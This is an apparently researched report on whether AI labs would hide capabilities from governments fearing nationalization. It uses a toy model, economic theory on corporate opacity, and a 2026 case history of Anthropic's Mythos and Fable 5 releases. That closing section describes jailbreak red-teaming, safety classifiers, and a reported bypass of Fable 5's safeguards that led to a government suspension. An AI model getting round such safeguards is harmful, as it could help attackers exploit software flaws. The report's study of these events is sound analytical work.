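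Kokotajlo also helped to write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about a leading American lab called OpenBrain. In early 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. It cites the model's dangers, but it also wants to focus on using Agent-2 for its own research. About 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know what the model can do. OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council and the Pentagon because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now", and because officials might be displeased if they found out another way. According to a footnote, the company also hopes for less red tape, help with security, federal action to override state laws, and perhaps steps to slow its competitors.

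In the scenario, disclosure does carry the risk of nationalization. A cabinet member raises the idea, and a staffer lists it in a memo as one of the president's options. His advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it, and he adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract instead. The writers based the story on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is still informed guesswork about how officials and executives would behave.

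Barnett and Scher treat this as an open research question, asking whether companies would tell the government about evidence that their systems were dangerous, and what could stop companies from doing poor work on the tests that would produce such evidence. Of these works, only the forum post gives nationalization as a reason for secrecy. The rest mostly describe labs hiding things from the public, Congress and each other.

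### A small model of the choice

The model below is this reference's own illustration of the choice. Its numbers are arbitrary and are meant only to show how the considerations trade off.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | The lab's value in private hands | 100 |
| s | The share of that value lost in a takeover | 0.6 |
| p | The chance of a takeover after disclosure | 0.2 |
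| q | The chance that officials discover a secret | Varies |
| r | The chance of a takeover after discovery | 0.5 |
| F | The penalty for hiding, if officials discover it | 5 |
| B | The contracts and protection that disclosure brings | 5 |
| D | The income lost by withholding | 3 |

A lab that discloses keeps V, receives B, and faces a chance p of losing sV. A lab that hides gives up D for certain. With probability q officials discover the secret, in which case the lab pays F and faces a chance r of losing sV. On average, the two choices are worth:

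- Disclosing: V − psV + B
- Hiding: V − qrsV − qF − D

Hiding pays only if the second amount is larger than the first. V appears in both and cancels out, which leaves this condition:

sV(p − qr) > B + D + qF

A lab has a reason to hide its progress if hiding reduces its expected loss from a takeover by more than the combined value of the benefits it gives up, the income it loses and the penalty it may have to pay.

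In the example, disclosing is worth 93. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding is worth 93.5, because the left side of the condition is 9 and the right side is 8.5. If the chance is 20%, the left side is 6 and the right side is 9, so hiding is worth only 90. The lab breaks even at a little over 11%. Once the chance of discovery reaches p/r, which is 40% here, qr is at least as large as p, and hiding no longer makes a takeover less likely. No lab should hide to avoid a takeover above that point, however valuable the lab is and however little secrecy costs.

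In this example, the lab has a weak incentive to hide its progress, although it faces a one-in-five chance of losing most of its value. Even if officials could never discover the secret, p would have to be above 13% for the lab to gain from hiding.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose that each person who knows it has a 0.5% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance of a leak then passes the break-even point once 25 people know. With 200 people, the number of researchers *AI 2027* puts in its inner circle, the chance is about 63%. Real leaks aren't independent, since one alarming event may push several people to speak at once. Kokotajlo expects AI to let companies do secret research with fewer people, which would make a leak less likely just as the stakes were rising.

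Changing one number at a time shows which considerations matter most.

| Change to the example | Hiding pays only if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Disclosure brings no contracts or protection (B = 0) | 26% |
| Discovery makes a takeover much likelier (r = 0.8) | 8% |
| A takeover costs the lab less (s = 0.4) | Hiding never pays |
| The lab is ten times as valuable (V = 1,000) | 37% |

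The lab's value is the most troubling of these factors. A lab that expected to build the most valuable technology in history would care little about losing contracts or subscriptions, or about fines of today's size. It would care mainly about whether hiding made a takeover less likely, so it might hide even if it thought officials had a one-in-three chance of finding out. The benefits of working with the government would probably grow too, but they might not grow as fast as the lab's value.

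Fair compensation would weaken the motive to hide progress, because owners would lose less in a takeover. Hiding a lab's best model could also reduce that compensation. Officials might pay only for what the market knew about, and the owners would have to prove in court the value of something they had denied having.

### Partial secrecy, rivals and discovery

The basic model treats disclosure as a single decision, but a lab can tell the agencies without telling the public. It then keeps the contracts and protection that disclosure brings, but still loses income by withholding its product. Suppose the lab breaks no rule, and the chance of a takeover is 10% if only the agencies know and 20% if everybody does. Telling only the agencies is then worth 96, more than either full disclosure or a secret with a 10% chance of discovery. It remains the best choice as long as the chance of a takeover when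 only the agencies know is about 14% or lower. If the agencies are just as likely to act without public pressure, telling only them is worth 90, the least of the three.

The choice therefore depends on who the lab thinks would start a takeover. If it expects defence officials to want control as soon as they see the model, briefing them could prompt a takeover. A quiet briefing offers some protection if the lab is more worried about frightened voters and angry members of Congress. A lab that talks to the agencies but not to the public may still fear a takeover, if it expects the pressure to come from outside the agencies.

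*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their unreleased models, recommends something similar. It argues that labs should give government bodies targeted access to these models and could receive privileged access to resources in return, while the public should get minimal or only high-level information, partly to avoid speeding up the race. This would benefit a lab under the assumptions above, but the public would have to rely on a small group of officials with their own reasons to keep the lab's progress quiet.

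In *AI 2027* this strategy works for several months and then fails. In October 2027 someone leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times* warning that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House tightens its control through a joint committee of government employees and company leaders. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but back down when employees protest. The White House has known about the company's progress all along, but briefing it does not protect OpenBrain once everyone else finds out.

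Hiding progress may also protect a lab less when a rival discloses similar progress. If one lab shows that its model can break into well-defended networks, officials may reasonably suspect that others can build the same thing. Suppose a rival's disclosure adds five percentage points to a silent lab's risk of takeover, whether or not anyone discovers its secret. At a 10% chance of discovery, hiding then reduces the lab's expected losses by 6 instead of 9, which is less than the 8.5 that hiding costs.

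A lab that discloses its progress has no reason to count this harm to the others. If there are four other labs of the same size, they lose 12 in total, while the disclosing lab gains 5 in contracts and protection. The labs as a group would do better if they all kept quiet, but each could gain by being the one that officials trusted. An agreement to stay silent would be hard to keep when researchers can leave for a rival.

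The first lab to disclose its progress might gain its rivals' computing power as well as contracts. In *AI 2027* the White House draws up a plan to use the DPA to take the data centres of the companies that are behind and give them to OpenBrain. According to *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the president goes further in one ending, effectively closing the projects of the five trailing companies and selling most of their computing power to the leader. SE Gyges, who reads the scenario as close to an OpenAI business plan, points out how good this would be for the leader. The other companies would be taken over because a rival disclosed its progress. A lab in second place would therefore have a reason to tell the government about its own progress quickly, before the leader persuaded officials that it was the only lab worth keeping.

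Secrecy can also cause the intervention it is meant to prevent, since Triolo lists a loss of visibility as one trigger for heavier control. The example already allows for this by making a takeover more than twice as likely after discovery as after disclosure. If a takeover were 80% likely after discovery, hiding would be worse than disclosing whenever the chance of discovery was above 25%, even for a lab with nothing else to lose. Labs don't fully control that chance, since they rent much of their computing power from other companies. Triolo cites reports that Amazon's cloud division told officials in June 2026 about a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.

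If a lab kept its progress secret for long enough, officials might be less likely to take it over when they found out. By then, the military might depend on the lab's products, or the lab might be so far ahead that any disruption looked too dangerous. A lab that expected this would have a reason to hide its progress for as long as it could.

### Two older theories

Economists studied a similar problem in Soviet factories, known as the ratchet effect. Planners paid managers a bonus for beating a production target, then raised the next target to match what the factory had achieved. In the simplest case, each year's target equals the previous year's output. A manager who produces one extra unit then earns a bonus for it this year but loses the same amount next year, because the target is one unit higher. The manager gains only a year's interest on the bonus, which is about 9% of its value at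 an interest rate of 10%. Managers therefore kept quiet about how much their factories could produce.

Private companies whose prices are set by a regulator can face the same problem. If such a company finds a cheaper way to work, the regulator may cut its prices at the next review, so the company has a reason to hide the improvement or put it off. This happens because the regulator can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed this in the 1980s and found that an efficient company will reveal how efficient it is early on only if the regulator pays it enough to make up for the harsher terms it expects later.

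The ratchet effect could matter to an AI lab even if the chance of outright nationalization were close to zero. If a lab showed officials that its model was good at finding software flaws, they might ask for early access to the next model, then priority over other customers, and later a say in its release. Each request would be reasonable and would build on what the lab had already shown. Hiding the capability would delay all of these requests.

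Fear of a takeover is less likely to make a lab hide its progress if regulators can compare it with other companies. If a rival openly sells a similar model, officials can roughly guess what a secretive lab can do. A lab that is well ahead has no such rival, so it has the strongest reason to understate its progress. It is also the lab whose progress officials would most want to know about.

The economist Raymond Vernon described a related problem, the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign company digs a mine, the host government needs its money and skill, and nobody knows how much ore there is, so the company can demand low taxes and a long contract. Once it has built the mine and found plenty of ore, it can't move either of them out of the country. The government no longer needs to offer those terms, so it raises taxes, rewrites the contract or takes the mine.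 The company can't hide the mine, but it can understate how much ore remains and how much it earns.

AI labs have made some investments of this kind, such as data centres and power plants. These can't move, and the more a lab has spent on them, the less it gains by threatening to leave. But a frontier model soon goes out of date, so the government would still need the lab's researchers after a takeover, whereas a mine keeps producing ore for decades under new managers. A lab's bargain with the state should therefore last longer than a mining company's.

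This protection would weaken if AI took over most of the work of improving AI. A government could then seize the computers and the weights and continue making progress with a small staff, so seizing a lab would be much more like seizing a mine. The lab would know this was happening before officials did. It would have most reason to hide how much of its research AI was doing, because that fact would weaken its bargaining position the most.

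Both theories suggest that a government could reduce secrecy by credibly promising not to use what it learns against the company. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that corporations develop AGI under conditions that include a lower risk of expropriation and shareholders from many countries. In the model, these conditions would reduce p or s and so the reward for hiding. Under Vernon's theory, however, a lab might not believe the promise, because the government would make it while it still needed the lab and would be tempted to break it later.

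A different theory suggests that officials may not want to find out about a lab's progress. *Secret Innovation* describes researchers who hide early work on a controversial idea from their managers. A manager who knew about the idea would refuse even a pilot study to avoid responsibility for it, so the researcher gathers evidence in secret and asks for approval once the idea looks promising. Researchers will do this even if they want exactly what their managers want. The manager won't monitor them even if monitoring is free and perfect, because both benefit from the manager not knowing. Officials who would be blamed for approving a risky training run are in a similar position. If they preferred not to ask, a lab could keep a secret more easily, and might keep it only until it had good results to show them.

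### Objections

Some founders may want the government involved, either for the security reasons Aschenbrenner gives or because it could help them beat competitors. For these founders a takeover costs much less than 60% of the lab's value, and for some it might be a gain. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a "voluntary" merger depends on founders like these, or on companies that see no better choice.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, feared a takeover in early 2026. He signed a deal with the Pentagon hours after it blacklisted Anthropic. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he defended the decision in a public question session on X and admitted that "optics don't look good". Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he said the government had not threatened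 his company, but called its treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". An executive can welcome the government as a customer and still fear what it might do. Altman was also renegotiating the contract at the time, so his public statements are weak evidence of what he wanted.

Companies also have reasons to show their progress whatever they think of the government. According to the forum post on secret intelligence explosions, founders such as Altman and Mark Zuckerberg seem to enjoy launching products in public, a famous product makes hiring easier, and investors care about users and revenue. Hiring will probably matter less as AI does more of the work, according to the post, which leaves money as the main obstacle to secrecy. Its middling guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, within a range of $70 million to $2 trillion. A company can't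 easily raise that much while hiding its progress, the best reason to invest in it, though it could sell weaker models or show its best one to a few investors in private. In the model, this would make D much larger than 3. If D were 7 or more, hiding would never be worthwhile.

Lab leaders also probably don't think about the decision this way. In the example, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 12% reverses the answer, and nobody could estimate the chance of a leak or a takeover that precisely. Executives are more likely to react to recent events, such as the blacklisting of a rival, than to estimates of probability. Those who built their companies by ignoring long odds might dismiss the risk altogether. The model can show which circumstances would make secrecy more tempting, but it can't predict what a particular executive will do.

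A lab's investors and its founder could also lose different amounts in a takeover. Suppose that investors would be compensated and lose only 20% of their value, while a founder would lose 90% of what he cared about because he would lose control. At a 10% chance of discovery, with the other numbers unchanged, the investors should want to disclose (3 against 8.5) and the founder should want to hide (13.5 against 8.5). He would then have to keep the secret from his investors as well as from the government. If he faced a personal penalty, such as prosecution, that he valued at 60 instead of 5, his 8.5 would rise to 14, and he would no longer gain by hiding.

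## Do companies in other industries hide value when they fear expropriation?

Frontier AI labs are too few and too new for a statistical study of how they respond to the risk of a takeover, but economists have studied similar threats in other industries, especially oil. The risk of expropriation, in which a state takes a company's assets or profits, varies widely between countries and industries, so researchers can check whether companies under more threat reveal less. Most of the studies suggest that they do. The effect looks large in countries with weak legal protection for property and close to zero where protection is strong. The researchers measured profits, cash and the quality of accounts, but not technical secrets.

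### Oil companies and opaque accounts

*Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, by Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, studies oil nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2002. Governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was high and political institutions were weak. An oil company in a country with weak institutions might therefore want to understate its profits when the oil price is high.

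Yukos, once Russia's largest oil company, was open about its value. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the first Russian oligarch to disclose his personal stake in a major company, and he invited foreigners onto the board. The company's market value rose fifteenfold in less than four years. The government then prosecuted him for tax fraud, imprisoned him and took the company. *The Resource Curse* (Durnev and Guriev, 2008) reports a widespread belief that the government was reacting to both his political ambitions and the company's openness about its value. One case can't show which mattered more. The paper also cites research showing that the affair hurt the shares of more transparent Russian companies more than those of less transparent ones, apparently because investors thought openness had become dangerous.

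Durnev and Guriev looked for the same pattern in 72 industries across 49 countries between 1990 and 2005. They reasoned that a government can take profits more easily when they come from luck, such as a high oil price, than when they come from skill. To estimate how exposed each industry was to expropriation, they measured how closely its value in the United States had followed the oil price since 1950. They combined ratings of each country's corruption, property rights, rule of law and similar conditions into an index of how predatory its government was.

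Opacity is harder to measure, because a company that keeps a secret well leaves little trace of it. They combined three indirect signs:

- The gap between a company's reported profit and its cash flow varies in ways that its sales and equipment don't explain.
- Trading in its shares suggests that insiders know more than other investors.
- Its share price mostly follows the whole market and reflects little news about the company itself.

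Industries that depended on the oil price were more opaque under more predatory governments, especially when oil was expensive. The estimates imply that Venezuela's oil industry was more opaque than its agriculture by 61% of the sample's average opacity, compared with 2% in Norway. The pattern also held for metals but not for food.

The evidence for this effect is only moderately strong. If there were no effect, chance would produce a main estimate this large about 9% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The effect disappeared when Durnev and Guriev replaced their index with a measure of how autocratic each country was, but it mostly returned when they also replaced the oil price with the size of each country's oil reserves.

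Durnev and Guriev also found that oil-dependent industries became more opaque in years when an election moved power from the right to the left. Companies don't choose when elections are held, so this is evidence against the reverse explanation, that opaque companies cause bad government by lobbying for it. A later version of their paper, titled *Resource Curse*, covers more than 16,000 companies in 84 countries and reaches the same conclusion.

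Other researchers have found similar patterns with different measures. Healy, Kuppuswamy and Serafeim found in *What Impedes Oil and Gas Companies' Transparency?* that oil and gas companies reveal less about their business in countries that are more corrupt, have nationalized more companies, or have fewer oil companies operating in them. The last finding fits the idea that officials find it harder to judge a company when they can't compare it with others.

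*The Dark Side of Disclosure* covers more than 70,000 ordinary companies in 121 countries. Those with audited accounts found it slightly easier to raise money but reported much more trouble with corruption, and on balance they grew more slowly. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Dark Side of Corporate Transparency in Developing Countries* (2017), a summary by the researchers, adds that the risk is worse where institutions are weak. However, the audits may not be what attracts corrupt officials, who may target companies for being successful, and successful companies are also more likely to hire auditors.

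Companies under predatory governments still have a reason to publish honest accounts, because they need investors' money. In Durnev and Guriev's model, the government learns whatever investors learn. As an example with arbitrary numbers, suppose that one company earns 100 and another earns 50, and that nobody can tell them apart unless they publish their accounts. The government takes 20% from the stronger company and 10% from the weaker one if it knows which is which. If both stay silent, it takes 15% from each, and investors value each at the average of 75. The table shows what the stronger company's original owners would keep.

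| Money the stronger company must raise | Owners keep if it discloses | Owners keep if it hides |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 58.3 |
| 10 | 70 | 71.7 |

Hiding value always saves the owners 5, because the government takes 15 instead of 20. But it also forces them to sell shares for less than they are worth. To raise 20, they have to give up shares worth 26.7, a loss of 6.7, so hiding leaves them worse off. To raise 10, they give up shares worth 13.3, a loss of 3.3, so hiding leaves them better off.

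In the full model, the strongest companies disclose their value and the weaker ones hide it. The ratchet effect suggests that the leader has the most to hide, but the Soviet factory managers it describes didn't have to sell shares to raise money. In the data, industries that needed more outside money were less opaque, which fits the model.

Opacity also has drawbacks for the companies that choose it. *Property rights protection, corporate transparency, and growth*, by Durnev, Errunza and Molchanov, covers 59 industries in 69 countries. It found that where property rights were weak, the industries with the most to gain from transparency invested less efficiently and grew more slowly than industries with less to gain from it.

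### Companies that want to look poor

American researchers have mostly studied milder threats than seizure. In 1978 Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman proposed that large companies attract political attention, so their managers choose accounting methods that make profits look smaller. A company that looks less profitable is a less tempting target for taxes, price controls and regulation. Accountants call this the political cost hypothesis.

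Researchers usually test whether companies hide value by estimating discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from managers' choices about when to count income and costs rather than from cash flow or the normal needs of the business. A manager can lower this year's reported profit by writing off old stock early or setting aside more money to cover customers who may not pay.

When American producers ask for protection from imports, the US International Trade Commission investigates whether foreign competition has harmed them, so poor results improve a company's chance of getting a tariff. *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) compared companies' reported accruals with the level that would be normal given their sales, plant and equipment. It found that managers lowered reported profits during the investigations, most of all in the year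 the commission finished its work.

Jerry Han and Shiing-wu Wang (1998) studied American oil companies after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and the price of petrol jumped. Refiners that stood to profit used accruals to lower the earnings they reported that quarter. This is probably the closest of these cases to a lab that makes a breakthrough, because the companies had a sudden windfall and feared that the public would notice it.

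Both studies rely on an estimate of what a company's accounts would normally look like, and this estimate is least reliable in unusually good or bad years. *The effects of firm growth*, by Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, showed that tests of this kind find manipulation too often if they don't allow for a company's growth rate. Industries that ask for protection from imports are usually doing badly, and the refiners were doing unusually well, so the tests may have counted some normal accounting as manipulation.

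The main finding did hold up in a later European test with newer methods. Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found that companies also understated their profits during investigations into whether foreign rivals were selling too cheaply, but less if they were raising money from investors or lenders at the time. One of the researchers explains in Smith School of Business' *Telling a Tale for a Tariff* that privately owned companies understated more than listed ones, whose managers don't want their share price to fall.

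### Other ways to protect value

A company can also keep its wealth in a form that officials can't easily take. *Sheltering Corporate Assets from Political Extraction* (Caprio, Faccio and McConnell, 2013) compared more than 30,000 companies in 109 countries and found that those in more corrupt countries held less of their wealth in cash and similar assets, and invested more in assets such as buildings, equipment and stock. King, Loncan and Khan (2025) explain that cash is easy to move and hard to trace, so officials can take it more easily than a factory. For mining companies, the mines are the most exposed asset because the threat is a government that wants the industry, rather than an official who wants a bribe.

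Comparing countries can't show that corruption causes companies to hold less cash, since corrupt countries differ in many other ways. Studies of sudden changes within one country have given conflicting answers. *Corruption and Corporate Financial Policy* (Ren and Zhao, 2016) found that Chinese companies held more cash after corrupt politicians in their province lost power, which fits the idea that they had held less to protect it from those politicians.

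The US evidence points the other way. In 2016 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia, and made bribery harder to prosecute. According to *How a Supreme Court Anti-Bribery Decision Helped Create a Corporate Protection Racket* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the companies most exposed to bribery then held more cash, presumably to pay for political protection. If they had been protecting their cash from officials, they should have held less.

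Companies can also delay investment. FREE Policy Briefs (2022) describes research by Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez on all the major oil companies' oil fields and other assets that started production between 1974 and 1999. Investment, production and tax payments all came about two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. The companies weren't hiding oil. A government that seizes a project early loses whatever the company has not yet invested, so a slow schedule gives it a reason to keep its promises.

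A company may also gain more by making itself valuable to the government than by hiding from it. In *The Limits of Financial Globalization*, the finance economist René Stulz (2005) notes that outside investors can lose money both to rulers and to the people who run the company. He uses "expropriation" broadly, to include regulation and taxes that serve the rulers' interests as well as confiscation. Transparency makes it harder for managers to cheat investors but easier for the state to take the company's profits. Managers can respond by making themselves indispensable, so that the company is worth much less without them. They can also invest in projects essential to the economy or beneficial to the rulers. A lab's defence work could protect it in the same way.

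Stulz also shows why fear of the state can hurt investors. Suppose a founder owns half of a company. If the state takes nothing, each dollar he leaves in the company is worth 50 cents to him, so he gains 50 cents by diverting it to himself. If the state takes 20% of whatever remains in the company, that dollar is worth only 40 cents to him, so he gains 60 cents by diverting it. Investors therefore want the founder to own a larger share, so that he has less reason to cheat them. CFA Institute's *The Limits of Financial Globalization* (2006), a summary of the paper, reports that data from 35 countries generally agree with the theory. But those tests measured ownership concentration, so they don't show whether companies became more secretive.

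Companies seem to benefit from friendly relations with the state. Durnev and Guriev cite studies showing that a company's value rises when its directors belong to the ruling party, and that governments are more likely to bail out companies with political connections. In *Corruption and Firm Growth*, Fisman, Guriev and colleagues used data on almost 88,000 companies in 141 economies and found that companies that paid no bribes tended to grow more slowly than those that did, mainly in very corrupt countries. This may be because growing companies need more permits and so meet more officials who want bribes.

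A company can court officials and still hide information. Stulz describes a study of Indonesia in which companies with close ties to the government were less transparent than companies without them. The researchers thought these companies were hiding the favours they received, but Stulz suggests that the companies may have feared what would happen if the government changed. An AI lab with close ties to one administration could have the same worry about the next.

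### What carries over to AI labs

The United States ranked close to Norway on Durnev and Guriev's index, so their results give little reason to expect that fear of seizure would make an American company secretive. They excluded the United States from their tests because they had used American data to measure how exposed each industry was. However, the index covers how a government treats business in general, while a lab cares about how officials treat AI companies. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 affected a single company, so they would barely change a national average.

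Labs also have assets that are hard to seize. Durnev and Guriev list 98 forced takeovers of foreign-owned companies in petroleum and 98 in manufacturing since 1955, but only 12 in services and 3 in the media. They assume that governments find it costly to expropriate high-technology industries, because much of the value is in what employees know. Model weights are more like cash because they are easy to move, but they lose their value within months.

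The American studies of political costs are closer to a lab's situation, because the companies in them feared officials' decisions more than seizure. But the companies Jones studied understated their strength to get government help. A lab usually gets contracts and permits by looking strong, so wanting help would push it to exaggerate. It would have a reason to understate its success only if it feared a reaction to that success, as the refiners did in 1990.

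A manager also gives up much less by hiding profit than a lab does by hiding a capability. If he writes off inventory early, the company still sells just as much and reports the missing profit in a later year. A lab that hides a capability loses the income from selling it, and a leak or a rival's release may expose it anyway. Managers' willingness to adjust their accounts is therefore weak evidence that a lab would hide a breakthrough.

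The nearest equivalent to a discretionary accrual is probably a lab's choice of how hard to try to get the best performance out of a model before it reports a score. A half-hearted test gives a low score without anyone having to lie. Tests of AI capabilities also have much looser standards than company accounts, which follow detailed rules and are audited, so a lab might find it easier to understate a result than an oil company would.

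The studies also assume that the state wants money. A government that wanted control of a model would care about the model's capabilities, even if the lab had never made a profit. A lab can report high revenue while revealing almost nothing about an internal model, and none of these studies' measures of opacity would detect this.

Needing outside money should discourage labs from secrecy, as it did the companies in these studies. But Durnev and Guriev's model assumes that the government sees everything investors see, whereas a privately owned lab can brief a few investors confidentially. This gets harder once a lab is listed on the stock market, because it has to give all its shareholders the same important information, which officials can also read.

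## What happened when labs disclosed dangerous capabilities in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced models that were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The US government's responses provide some direct evidence of how it would treat an AI lab that admitted its model was dangerous, which studies of oil companies and tariff investigations can only hint at. Days after Anthropic released one of these models to the public, the government forced the company to withdraw it for more than two weeks. The government responded much more mildly to the other announcements.

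### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it didn't plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of these flaws without human direction.

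Anthropic had a commercial interest in these claims, but outsiders could check some of them. It had reported the flaws it described to the software's maintainers, who had fixed them. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document that changes if the document does. Once developers have fixed a flaw, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the company had the document in April. This method lets a lab prove later that it knew something without revealing it at the time.

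Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, and it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials before the launch. It gave up sales by restricting access to the model, but it didn't hide its progress.

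The government reacted the same day. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting and warned them to prepare for attacks by models like Mythos. Anthropic had presented the restriction on the model as its own decision, but three days after the meeting Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox News that the company had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out".

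The announcement improved Anthropic's position in Washington. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over the label. Even so, on 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos. One official complained that Anthropic was using the model "to find friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that before the end of April, White House staff were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label.

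The attention also reduced Anthropic's control over whom it could sell to. About 50 organizations, including the National Security Agency, had the model by late April, and Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports, citing an administration official, that the White House had told the company it opposed the plan. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that officials had security concerns and that some, including the White House adviser David Sacks, also thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

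No licensing rule covered the model at the time, so this was only an objection, but a company with a court case against one department has good reason not to anger the others. Anthropic eventually expanded access in October, when it opened a wider programme with three levels. Security professionals can apply through it to use the company's most capable models, including a newer version of Mythos.

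Mythos also sped up work on new rules. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure. After several delays, President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary early access on 2 June.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

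On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, and Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past the limit would still not reach anything dangerous.

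Anthropic warned at the launch that nobody could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had also told the government about the launch date several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in an *Axios* report. The report is quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, a blog post that collects early press coverage.

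On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. When prompted, the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

On Friday Amodei told about half a dozen senior officials, in three calls, that the bypass was narrow and didn't expose the model's most dangerous abilities. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted. The administration explains what happened next by saying that Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

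At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. He cited laws covering civilian technology that foreign military intelligence services could use. Under the deemed export rule, the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening.

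Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. It privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence, and Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip-making equipment from reaching particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the power already existed but had never been used against a whole product worldwide. Export control experts quoted by the Miami Herald doubted that the power applied at all. Customers use an AI model over the internet without receiving a copy, and the regulations don't control remote access.

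Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June. They asked whether other models on sale had the same abilities, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, answered some of these questions at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to. He wouldn't confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself.

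It is hard to tell how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the body that Kessler named as the source of the government's assessments seems to have thought highly of the safeguards that worried his bureau. But this is Anthropic's summary of the center's findings, and the government may have had other information. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous claims that officials feared a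 group linked to China would use the bypass to reach Mythos.

Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists what Anthropic had promised in return:

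- to look for security risks in its models and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

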